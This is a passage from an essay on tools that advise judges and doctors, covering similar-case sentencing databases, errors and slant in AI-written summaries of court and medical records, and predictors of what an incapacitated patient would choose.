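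The system's developers at the University of Strathclyde first tried to use official records, but these lacked the detail needed to identify cases that were really alike. They collected their own data, eventually covering about 15,000 sentences, and asked judges how they compared cases. When a defendant had several convictions, judges sometimes focused on the worst offence and treated the rest as background, and sometimes considered the whole course of conduct, so the system let them search either way.

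It then failed for reasons unrelated to its design. The threat of legislation receded and its supporters among the senior judges moved on. Managers in the courts service decided against training the clerks who were supposed to enter new cases, and against checking the quality of their entries. As the data aged, judges lost interest. Tata and colleagues think a new version would be more likely to succeed today, because Scotland now has permanent bodies that could run it.

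New South Wales has run a similar system for longer than anywhere else. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Judicial Information Research System (JIRS)* describes how users start with the pattern of sentences for an offence, narrow it by the characteristics of the case, and open summaries of individual cases, with links to the judgments where available. In 2018 the state abolished several kinds of sentence, including good behaviour bonds and community service orders, so even a past case that closely matches the present one may have ended in a sentence that judges can no longer impose. Law Society Journal's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System* reports that the commission has since adapted the statistics to the new options.

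In Japan, the users of a sentencing database include people who have never sentenced anybody. UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Tokyo, explains that three professional judges and six randomly selected voters normally decide the facts and the sentence together. According to a newspaper report quoted in Mutantfrog's blog post *Fuzzy sentencing*, someone enters facts in ten categories, such as the weapon and whether the crime was premeditated, and the database shows a bar chart of the sentences in similar cases. Japan's Supreme Court took the position that the results "do not act as a restraint on sentencing".

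A 2014 ruling by the same court complicates that. A mixed panel had sentenced two parents to 15 years each for a fatal assault on their young daughter, though prosecutors had asked for 10. The Supreme Court cut the sentences to 10 and 8 years because the panel had not given concrete and persuasive reasons for going so far beyond the usual range. Panels may still depart from that range, but they must explain why. These trials are still a regular part of Japanese justice. The Supreme Court of Japan's statistical report on them, *裁判員裁判の実施状況について*, counts 20,167 defendants from 2009 to the end of 2025.

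In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing a tool that analyses past cases and recommends a specific sentence for offences such as drug possession. The magistrate can accept or reject the recommendation. But a magistrate who sees only the recommended sentence can't read the past cases behind it and check whether they differ in relevant ways from the current one.

China puts the most pressure on its judges to follow similar past cases. Since July 2020 they have had to search for such cases in several situations, such as when no rule clearly applies or the court's president is supervising the case. The Diplomat (2019) described early attempts to build an "abnormal judgment warning" for decisions that differ greatly from similar ones. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, found through fieldwork and official documents that judges who receive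 such an alert must justify the difference to their court's leadership before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose corrections. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province called a related system, which drafts whole judgments, "multiple-choice justice".

Prosecutors also have such tools. In Shanghai's "206" system, a prosecutor enters the details of a case and the software recommends similar ones, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026). The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of an Oxford inventory of AI in criminal justice, records that training in the country's tools is neither mandatory nor systematic.

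A Chinese judge who receives an alert still has formal authority over the sentence, but the alert is only advice if the judge can depart from it without penalty. The Japanese ruling and the Chinese alerts both require reasons, which is not a problem in itself, since judges should have reasons. But the Japanese panel gives its reasons in a judgment that the parties can read and appeal, while the Chinese judge has to give them to superiors in advance and would probably find it easier to change the draft.

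South Korea is at the planning stage. Choi and Oh (2026) report that its Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. They reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. They also argue that developers should treat guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as three separate predictions, because deciding what a system predicts has legal consequences.

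### Patients like this one

Electronic records let doctors search far more past cases than anyone could remember. In 2011 Jennifer Frankovich and colleagues at Stanford described a 13-year-old girl with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who seemed to be at risk of a blood clot. Drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding, and the doctors found no studies that settled whether to give one to a child like her. They searched the hospital's records for other children with lupus and found 98, of whom 10 had developed clots. Clots were more common among those with her complications, so the doctors gave her the drug within a day of her admission. Stanford later set up a service whose specialists run such searches for doctors on request.

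A search for similar past cases is good for showing how often something happened, but much less reliable for judging whether a treatment works, because earlier doctors chose who got the treatment, often for reasons they never wrote down. Suppose a search finds 100 patients similar to the current one. Half received a drug, and doctors mostly gave it to those who looked frail.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
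|---|---|---|
| Looked frail | 18 of 40 (45%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Looked well | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| **All patients** | 19 of 50 (38%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

Fewer patients died with the drug in both groups. But if nobody recorded how frail the patients looked, the doctor sees only the bottom row and concludes that the drug is dangerous. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Finding 10,000 similar patients instead of 100 would make the misleading figure more precise without correcting it. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns the drug at random.

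For the woman in the coma, the missing reasons are partly moral. A search might find 20 patients with the same scan results and reflexes, 18 of whom died. Some may have died because doctors withdrew life support, and her doctors need to know what led to that decision. One family may have agreed to it because the patient had always dreaded dependence, and another because the doctor sounded certain. The chart may record only that the family agreed.

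### The argument from like treatment

A list of past sentences doesn't tell a judge what to do until someone adds an argument. The usual one has two premises:

1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. This case is like those past cases in every respect that matters.
3. So the court should sentence this man as courts sentenced those people.

The second premise failed in an Australian case, *The Queen v Pham*, which the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 9* (2015) summarises. Pham pleaded guilty to importing 577.1 grams of heroin and was sentenced to eight and a half years. An appeal court in Victoria cut this to six years, relying partly on a table and graph of 32 other cases arranged by drug quantity. The High Court of Australia set that decision aside. The appeal court had treated quantity as the only thing that made one courier's offence more serious than another's. The table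 also left out offenders with relevant previous convictions, but Pham had several convictions and had been in prison. Software that selected cases by drug quantity and the absence of relevant convictions would have returned the wrong ones, however well it worked.

So it matters who picks the features that make cases similar. In Scotland, the judges who would use the system helped define similarity. Luo reports that internal court authorities often define it in China. In a system built on embeddings, similarity depends largely on the text the model learned from. Nobody chose that definition, so it is hard to defend as a choice.

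Better statistics help up to a point. Tata and colleagues cite research on shoplifting sentences in England which found that, once researchers had accounted for the 20 most influential factors in the sentencing guidelines, further factors added no meaningful information. That suggests a limited list of features could be enough. But this kind of research identifies the features that influenced judges, while the second premise depends on the features that should influence them. If judges had sentenced unemployed defendants more harshly, adding employment status would make the search better at matching past sentences but worse at finding cases that are alike in the ways that matter. Some influences on judges are also missing from the data. Tata and colleagues note that an English survey, which asked judges to record their reasons for every Crown Court sentence from 2010 to 2015, could miss the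 influence of a defendant's demeanour or perceived race.

The first premise is harder to reject. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Sentencing guidelines* quotes a good reason for it: the result "ought to depend as little as possible upon the identity of the judge". One burglar shouldn't get six months and another two years for doing the same thing because they appeared before different judges.

The argument runs into trouble when the past sentences were unjust. Suppose five burglars like this man each got three years for an offence that deserved one. Giving him three years does nothing for them and wrongs a sixth person. If he gets one year, the five can complain about their own sentences, and the remedy is to shorten those. The first premise can't settle the matter alone, because a court could satisfy it by giving all six burglars one year or all six three years. The conclusion follows only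 if the past sentences were roughly right, or if the predictability of matching them is worth some injustice.

Defenders of consistency can fairly answer that a judge who sets aside past sentences whenever they seem unjust makes sentencing depend on the individual judge again. Appeal courts and sentencing councils are better placed than a single judge to correct a whole pattern, and the same data can help them. *AI-Powered Resentencing*, from the American platform Redo.io, describes how the platform's models search prison records for people serving excessive sentences for less serious offences, so that lawyers and prosecutors can ask for a review. Here, a sentence that differs from those in similar cases prompts a review instead of guiding new sentences.

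### Casuistry, precedent and patterns

Casuistry is an older method that moral philosophers use to reason from cases. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They had worked on a US commission on research ethics whose members often agreed about particular cases but disagreed about principles. A casuist starts with paradigm cases, in which nearly everyone accepts the verdict, and asks how a new case differs from each and whether the differences matter.

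For the woman in the coma, one paradigm is a patient who clearly refused long-term ventilation in writing, in which case doctors should stop ventilation. Another is a patient with a fair chance of recovery who had asked for every treatment, in which case they should continue. Suppose the woman once told her sister, after visiting a nursing home, that she "could never live like that". This resembles a refusal, but it was casual, and she may have been thinking of permanent dependence rather than a few weeks on a ventilator. Her remark therefore counts for more if her doctors expect lasting dependence than if they think she may go home.

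A casuist picks a paradigm because its verdict is clearly right. Software can help find cases for this kind of reasoning, but it selects them by how close they are to the current case, whether or not they were decided well. Nor can a reader tell from a distance of 3 why one difference between the cases matters more than another.

Search tools also share a weakness of casuistry. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal complained that Jesuit casuists could find a case to excuse almost anything. A judge could similarly adjust a search tool's filters until the range fits the sentence they already prefer. Recording the filters would make this easier to catch.

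A precedent is an earlier decision that a court uses in its legal reasoning. A higher court's precedent can bind a lower court, and other precedents can persuade by the quality of their reasons. A bar chart of past sentences contains no reasoning, though a search result like this can easily look like precedent. Australia's High Court has held that figures giving only the lengths of past sentences are not useful, because they don't show why judges chose those lengths. In *Pham*, three judges thought courts should avoid tables and graphs of federal sentences altogether. The other two thought statistics could serve as a yardstick, provided that judges understand how the figures were compiled and don't treat the range as a limit. The second view seems better, since a judge with no figures relies on memory, which is harder to check.

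The fact that most burglars got ten months is a reason to give the next one ten months only if something else is also true. For example, if many judges reached similar sentences independently, their agreement is some evidence that the sentence is reasonable. If defendants relied on the pattern when deciding how to plead, fairness is a reason to respect it.

China's official case collections carry more weight than a pattern of past decisions but less than binding precedent. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Firm Guiding Hand of the Supreme People's Court and Administrative Cases* explains that the court's judicial committee approves a few "guiding cases", which a former judge calls "de facto binding". That may overstate their effect, since by the end of 2022 more than half of Chinese courts had never cited one. A larger, lower-ranking database held 5,216 edited reference cases in December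 2025. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) reports that judges must search this database and rule in line with similar cases in it. Because officials choose and edit the cases, even a perfect search returns only decisions they want judges to follow.

### Anchoring and consistency

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects lawyers too. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter in an invented case. The participants first set the prosecutor's demand by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded. Those who threw a 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave about eight.

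A range drawn from similar cases is more informative than a roll of dice, and a judge who moves towards a good range probably improves the sentence. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that judges would ignore a bad range. In the burglary example, changing one weight moved the range from 6–10 months to 18–24 months, and both ranges would look equally official on the screen.

There is little evidence that these systems make sentences more consistent. *Judicial Information Research System*, a 1999 account of the New South Wales system, calls it an outstanding success and reports "a perceptible shift in practice" in some areas, but this does not show whether similar cases received more similar sentences. In Scotland, the official data are so poor that Tata and colleagues could not establish whether unwarranted disparities exist, let alone whether an information system would reduce them.

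The best measurements come from American federal sentencing guidelines, which set ranges by rule instead of retrieving similar cases. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith found that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 4.9 months to 3.9 after the guidelines took effect in 1987. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. If detailed official ranges lose much of their effect once judges are free to depart from them, a chart that judges are free to ignore probably has a modest effect at best. Alerts like China's could well have a larger effect, because departing from the pattern has consequences for the judge.

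Greater consistency would also be weaker evidence of good sentencing than it seems. Suppose sentences for one kind of burglary run from 6 to 18 months, with an average of 12, and every judge who sees the chart moves halfway towards the average. The next sentences run from 9 to 15 months. If judges then see only those recent cases and do the same again, the range shrinks to 10.5 to 13.5 months. The judges agree more closely, but they are no longer deciding independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that 12 months is the right sentence.

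## Summaries of the record

A range of sentences from past cases can pull a judge towards a number. A summary of the case file is also advice, even though it contains no such number and recommends nothing, because the person or AI that wrote it chose which facts to include, their order and their wording. A judge or doctor who reads only the summary bases the decision on those facts alone.

### Two accurate summaries of one file

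Suppose the man convicted of burglary got two years' probation. After a year, a judge must decide whether to revoke it and send him to prison. His file runs to 300 pages and records, among much else, that he:

- kept 20 of 24 appointments and missed three of the other four in the fortnight after his mother died
- failed two drug tests in the first two months and passed the ten since then
- worked in a warehouse from June until it closed in October, and has had no job since
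- argued with a neighbour in September, when police came but arrested nobody

One summary might read: "He has missed four appointments and failed two drug tests. In September police attended a dispute with a neighbour. He is unemployed." Another might read: "He has kept 20 of 24 appointments, and most of his absences followed his mother's death. His last ten drug tests were negative. He worked until his employer closed."

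A judge who read only the first summary might well send him to prison, while one who read only the second would probably let him continue. Yet someone who checked both against the file line by line would find no false statements.

A longer summary would be fairer, but someone would still have to choose what to include. The mother's death matters a great deal if the judge wants to know whether the man deliberately defied the order, and less if the judge only wants to know whether he will miss more appointments. Anyone who decides whether to include it is taking a view on which question the judge should ask.

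### How a language model writes a summary

The software collects documents from the record and adds a prompt, an instruction such as "summarise this hospital stay for the next doctor". A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the summary is complete. Training has made the model favour text that resembles good summaries. The software does not list the facts in the file and decide whether to include each one unless developers build it to do so.

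People make some of the choices before the model starts, including how much of the record to give it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested a tool in San Diego that could handle only 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that this limited a summary to two notes. Current models accept far more text.

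The wording of the prompt also affects what a summary includes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at a Dutch hospital. Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, wrote the tool's prompt, which tells the model to prioritize clinically relevant information and leave out routine details. The exact text is proprietary, so outsiders can't check what counts as relevant.

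### Five kinds of error

The examples below are again from the man's probation file.

| Error | In the file | In the summary | Can a reader notice it without the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about violence | "He has a history of violence" | Only if it clashes with something else the reader knows |
| Omission | Ten negative drug tests | No mention of them | Only if the reader expects to find them |
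| Lost uncertainty | "Possibly drunk at appointment" | "Drunk at appointment" | No |
| Changed emphasis | 20 of 24 appointments kept | "He repeatedly missed appointments" | The loaded wording is visible, but not the facts that would correct it |
| Copied error | Another man's failed test, filed by mistake | "He failed three drug tests" | No, and opening the file may not help |

A summary that leaves out the uncertainty in a medical record can do lasting harm. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy", which could lead doctors to avoid a useful drug for years.

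AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, sometimes invent details that are easy to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of three commercial scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A doctor who knows that the patient telephoned will spot the error immediately, but in another doctor's later summary the invented examination would look like an ordinary finding.

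Summaries probably often copy errors from the record, because the notes that people write are less reliable than they look. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Clinicians had also recorded tentative judgements as certain. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis, which a summary faithful to the note would repeat.

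### Clinical summaries checked against charts

Most studies find that AI summaries omit information more often than they invent it. In San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries by an early version of GPT-4. Kahl and colleagues counted 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information. One of the five could have affected treatment, because the summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note had recorded it as "severe".

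Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, looked systematically for errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, they found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries and invented information in 42%, though the average potential for harm was low. Physicians in San Diego reported only what they happened to notice, which may partly explain the much lower count of inventions there.

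Mehri and colleagues had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by the model GPT-4o, without telling them which was which. The AI summaries were shorter and scored slightly lower for completeness, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 against 5 for the physicians'. Scores for correctness did not differ significantly. Both of the clinicians reviewing a summary trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and 85.3% when the AI had. The reviewers found no invented information, but they didn't have the patients' full charts, so they could easily have missed something invented but plausible.

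Reviewers who can open the full record are better able to find what a summary left out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built software that lists facts a summary may have omitted. They gave two physicians these lists and the complete notes for 25 hospital stays, and the physicians confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. This count is generous because an omission counted even if only one physician confirmed it. The software also learned which facts matter from summaries that doctors had written earlier, so if those doctors rarely mentioned what patients wanted, it will rarely flag a patient's wishes as missing.

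Other AI checkers do badly with omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes, removed a fact from some copies and added or altered one in others, then tested whether eight designs of AI checker rated the flawed copy below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

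In a blinded comparison, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* found that one-line AI summaries scored higher than physicians' own for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing each chart. Doctors without an AI summary often skim the chart, and nobody records what they skip.

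### Slanted summaries

A slant in summaries can be too subtle to notice until thousands of them are compared. Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender, for *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. Four language models then wrote 29,616 summaries of the two sets of records, at various lengths.

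Meta's Llama 3 summarized men's and women's records alike. Google's Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. Its summaries described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Invented details were too rare to explain the gap, which came mostly from omissions in the women's summaries.

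The overall differences are modest, and Rickman did not test whether they change how much care anyone receives. The records were short, and both models date from 2024. But a social worker who read only the woman's summary could not know that a man with the same record would have got a more alarming one.

In criminal justice, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026) looked for a racial slant in AI-written legal memos and found a different slant. They took 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences, varied the suspect's name and race, and wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote more than 140,000 memos, some for a prosecutor and some for a defence lawyer, each with a score for how strongly the case favoured charges.

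Race made no significant difference. The average score favoured charges for nearly every report and fell below the midpoint only when the flaw was severe. With the more detailed defence prompt, minor and moderate flaws lowered the average score by only 4 to 6 points out of 100, while severe flaws lowered it by 35. One memo for a defence lawyer emphasised that the suspects had hidden goods in a shop but omitted the police report's mention of them paying.

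The high scores alone are weak evidence of a bias. Pulvino and colleagues did not compare them with real prosecutors' decisions on the same reports, and many of those reports may have justified charges. In the defence prompts, the researchers asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score there could simply be a good forecast. Most legal flaws had little effect, which is more worrying because a prosecutor who relied on such a memo could miss a reason to drop the case. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, and newer models need to be tested separately.

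A police report gives the officer's account, so even a balanced summary by a better model would present only one side.

### Where hospitals, probation services and courts use them

Hospitals already use AI summaries on a large scale. In Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), an Epic spokesperson says its patient summaries are used more than 16 million times a month. The Dutch hospital now gives its doctors AI-drafted discharge summaries, which they must review and edit. Duke University's hospitals use a tool called Scout to answer questions about a patient's record. Scout links every claim to its source, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026).

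Human review does not always catch the errors in AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a trial on 100 admissions in which junior doctors edited AI drafts less than drafts written by people, although senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

Use in criminal justice is at an earlier stage. The UK Ministry of Justice's AI Action Plan for Justice (2025) describes pilots in which software transcribes and summarises probation officers' meetings. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, and tells judges to make sure the summary is accurate. Pulvino and colleagues note that some prosecutors' offices in the United States report using AI to draft charging documents and analyse evidence.

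### Whether summarising is part of judging

Lord Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI can help judges work through huge quantities of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but should never replace human judges. He says people must check its output for accuracy and for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

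Some treat summarising a record as preparation for the judgment, while others see it as part of the judgment. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, states that deciding what a record can safely omit "requires judgment". Pulvino and colleagues write that a law that forbids AI to make important legal decisions can still let lawyers use drafting tools that influence those decisions indirectly.

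Sumption's side has a good reply: judges have always relied on other people's summaries. Clerks prepare notes, probation officers write reports, and lawyers pick a few hundred documents out of thousands. If the judge is still the one judging in those cases, it is hard to see why a summary written by software would change that.

But courts have ways of correcting human summaries. The defence lawyer can point out what the prosecutor left out, and a judge can ask a probation officer why the report doesn't mention the mother's death. If every court in a country used the same AI product to summarise records, any slant would recur in every case, and both sides' lawyers might be working from its summaries.

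Sumption also concedes a good deal to the critics by setting his condition, since nobody can tell whether a summary has lost a nuance without reading the original passage. A summary involves more judging when people could reasonably disagree about what is relevant. Unlike a list of the dates on which the man missed appointments, a paragraph on "how he has responded to probation" does some of the judge's work.

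### What the decision-maker must read

A judge or doctor can't read everything, but should read the original wording of any passage that could change the decision. For the man on probation, that includes the reports of each alleged breach and whatever he or his lawyer submitted in reply. For the woman in the coma, it includes the test results behind the prognosis and any record of her wishes. Summaries are an especially poor guide to a patient's wishes. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that current models are still poor at capturing "personal, emotional, and value-based information".

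Some files are shorter than they seem because they contain boilerplate. After software removed it, the notes for the hospital stays that Lin and colleagues studied averaged about 580 sentences per stay, which a doctor could read in roughly 40 minutes. Intensive-care notes may well be longer, but reading them is still not much to ask of a doctor before withdrawing life support.

The woman's lifetime record is a harder case. Suppose it has 4,000 pages, each page takes a minute to read, and her doctor has two hours before meeting the family. The doctor could spend the first hour reading 60 pages chosen at random. If one page in 20 contains something important that the summary left out, the chance of finding at least one such page is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Random reading is therefore a good way to detect a summary that is poor throughout. But if only one page records her remark that she "could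 never live like that", the chance of finding it is 60 in 4,000, or 1.5%.

The doctor should therefore spend the second hour searching for advance directives, notes of family meetings and earlier conversations about treatment. The doctor should also tell the family what the summary says about the patient's wishes and ask what is missing. Her sister heard the remark, so she can notice that it is missing without opening the file. The man on probation can also spot omissions in his own summary if the court shows it to him.

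Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, where some lawyers have as many as 1,000 clients and only a few hours for each. The interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to go through large volumes of digital evidence, and wanted a human to verify the results. A lawyer with 40 hours of police video and three hours to spend on the case can't watch all of it to verify them. The lawyer can watch the arrest and the search, and use the software to find other moments worth watching.

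When there isn't time to read even the crucial passages, the person deciding should wait if possible. The woman's doctors can usually continue treatment for another day and stop it later, but they can't resume it after she has died.

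## Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would choose

The woman in the coma left no written instructions, and her remark to her sister is the closest thing to a statement of her wishes. Reading her record more carefully can't recover wishes that nobody wrote down, so researchers have proposed software that predicts what a patient like her would choose. *Patient preference predictors revisited* found no such system in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. Yet about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*.

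### Substituted judgment, best interests and advance directives

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for such decisions. Doctors and surrogates should first look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient, while still able to decide, gave instructions about future treatment. If there is none, or it doesn't cover the situation, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate should act in the patient's best interests, choosing what would benefit the patient most by the standards of a reasonable person.

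These standards can conflict. Suppose the woman would probably recover enough to live fairly contentedly in a nursing home, a life she had always dreaded. Her best interests might favour continuing treatment, while substituted judgment might favour stopping it. If she had refused such treatment in a directive, her surrogate wouldn't have to apply either standard.

Philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler quote, called advance directives "performative", meaning that signing one is an act of deciding, much like making a will. The woman never made such a decision, so even a perfect prediction that she would refuse treatment is only evidence of what she would have chosen.

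*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. Software can help only with the factual question, which is itself ambiguous, because a man who badly wants to live might still refuse an intravenous drug out of terror of needles. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, think a predictor should follow his deeper values and ignore the refusal. That seems right, but it makes the software harder to test, because researchers can compare its predictions only with what people say they would choose.

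### How often surrogates are right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe a medical situation to people who can still decide, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. The usual source is Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's review of 16 such studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a later paper by the same authors, summarises the review's results and reports that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a newer review of studies relevant to dementia, gives a median of 71%.

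Some papers describe surrogates as no better than chance. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". The 2006 review doesn't support this if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Individual studies come closer to chance. Howard and colleagues, in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, give a range of 54% to 68%.

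There is a stricter meaning of chance, on which the claim is more plausible. If nearly all patients want a treatment, a surrogate can be right nearly every time without knowing anything about the particular patient. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the answers would match if surrogates said "yes" and "no" as often as they did, but at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than that, and 1 means perfect agreement. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke decisions with the same main title as the review, shows how much difference correcting for chance makes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 191 of 200 pairs both said yes and one pair both said no, so observed agreement was 96%. But 195 patients and 195 surrogates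 said yes, so expected agreement was 95.1% and kappa was only 0.18. Someone who always predicted "yes" would have been right 195 times, three more than the surrogates.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because these scenarios were easier. They were much more accurate than a coin toss, but on average their knowledge of the patient gave them no advantage over knowing what most Americans want. The rule and the surrogates may still have been right about different patients, in which case using both would be better than using either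 one.

The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict more accurately after discussing treatment with the patient. The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate when they had discussed treatment with the patient or when the patient had chosen them. However, the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

### Three ways to build a predictor

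Annette Rid and David Wendler published the best-known design, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population about their age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. They would then fit a statistical model that predicts the choices from the characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation and get a probability, such as an 80% chance that this patient would refuse a ventilator.

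Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for that number. Doctors and family could consider it in their discussion, treatment could follow it unless the surrogate objected, or treatment could follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it wrong. Only the first use is advice in the sense used here, because the other two make the prediction the default.

In Earp and colleagues' 2024 design, developers would get permission from the patient or a surrogate to collect the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and perhaps transcripts of conversations with doctors. They would then further train, or fine-tune, an existing language model on this material so that it assigns higher probabilities to text like the patient's. They could give medical records more weight than, say, shopping history by training on them more times. Doctors or relatives would ask the model what the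 patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the family should have. As of April 2026, the group had not finished and tested a detailed prototype.

In the newest design, people answer questions while they are still able to. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that presents scenarios, learns how a person trades off priorities such as longevity, comfort and independence, and applies this to new situations. As a simple example, suppose a man would rather have one year at home than two in a nursing home, but would rather have four years in a nursing home than one at home. If every year counts equally, a year in a nursing home is worth between a quarter and a half as much to him as a year at home. He should therefore accept a treatment that gives him five years in a nursing home instead of one at home. His answers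 don't show whether he would accept one that gives him only three.

A system like this can show which answers led to a prediction, something a model tuned on thousands of emails can't easily do. But it works only for people who take part before they fall ill, which is also the main weakness of advance directives. A participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning future care, said that when the subject comes up, parents in their eighties reply, "hey, I'm still alive".

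### What the tests show

The largest test is a Swiss study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. The study used fivefold cross-validation, so the models were tested on people whose data had not been used to build them. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than their partners did.

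This is good evidence that software can match surrogates on one question. How much the model learned about individuals depends on how evenly the answers were split. If two-thirds of participants had wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would have scored 67%. The result is also weak evidence about questions like the woman's, where the patient's heart is beating and her family must decide how long to continue treatment.

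NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of its scenario-based predictor. The reliability of such a figure depends on how many people took part. Suppose researchers tried a predictor on 12 people, with one question each, and it got 10 right. Its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%, a range that includes the surrogates' 68%. Asking each person more questions would narrow the range somewhat, but recruiting more people would narrow it more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Comparing 86.7% directly with 68% would also be a mistake, because easier scenarios alone raised surrogates' accuracy by ten points in Shalowitz and colleagues' paper.

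*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports less encouraging results. After seeing 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney, language models predicted that person's other choices little or no better than before. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time in one setting and 76% in another. The choices contained enough information, but prompting a language model with them was a poor way to use it. These choices were about other people's treatment, so the result may not apply to choices about one's own.

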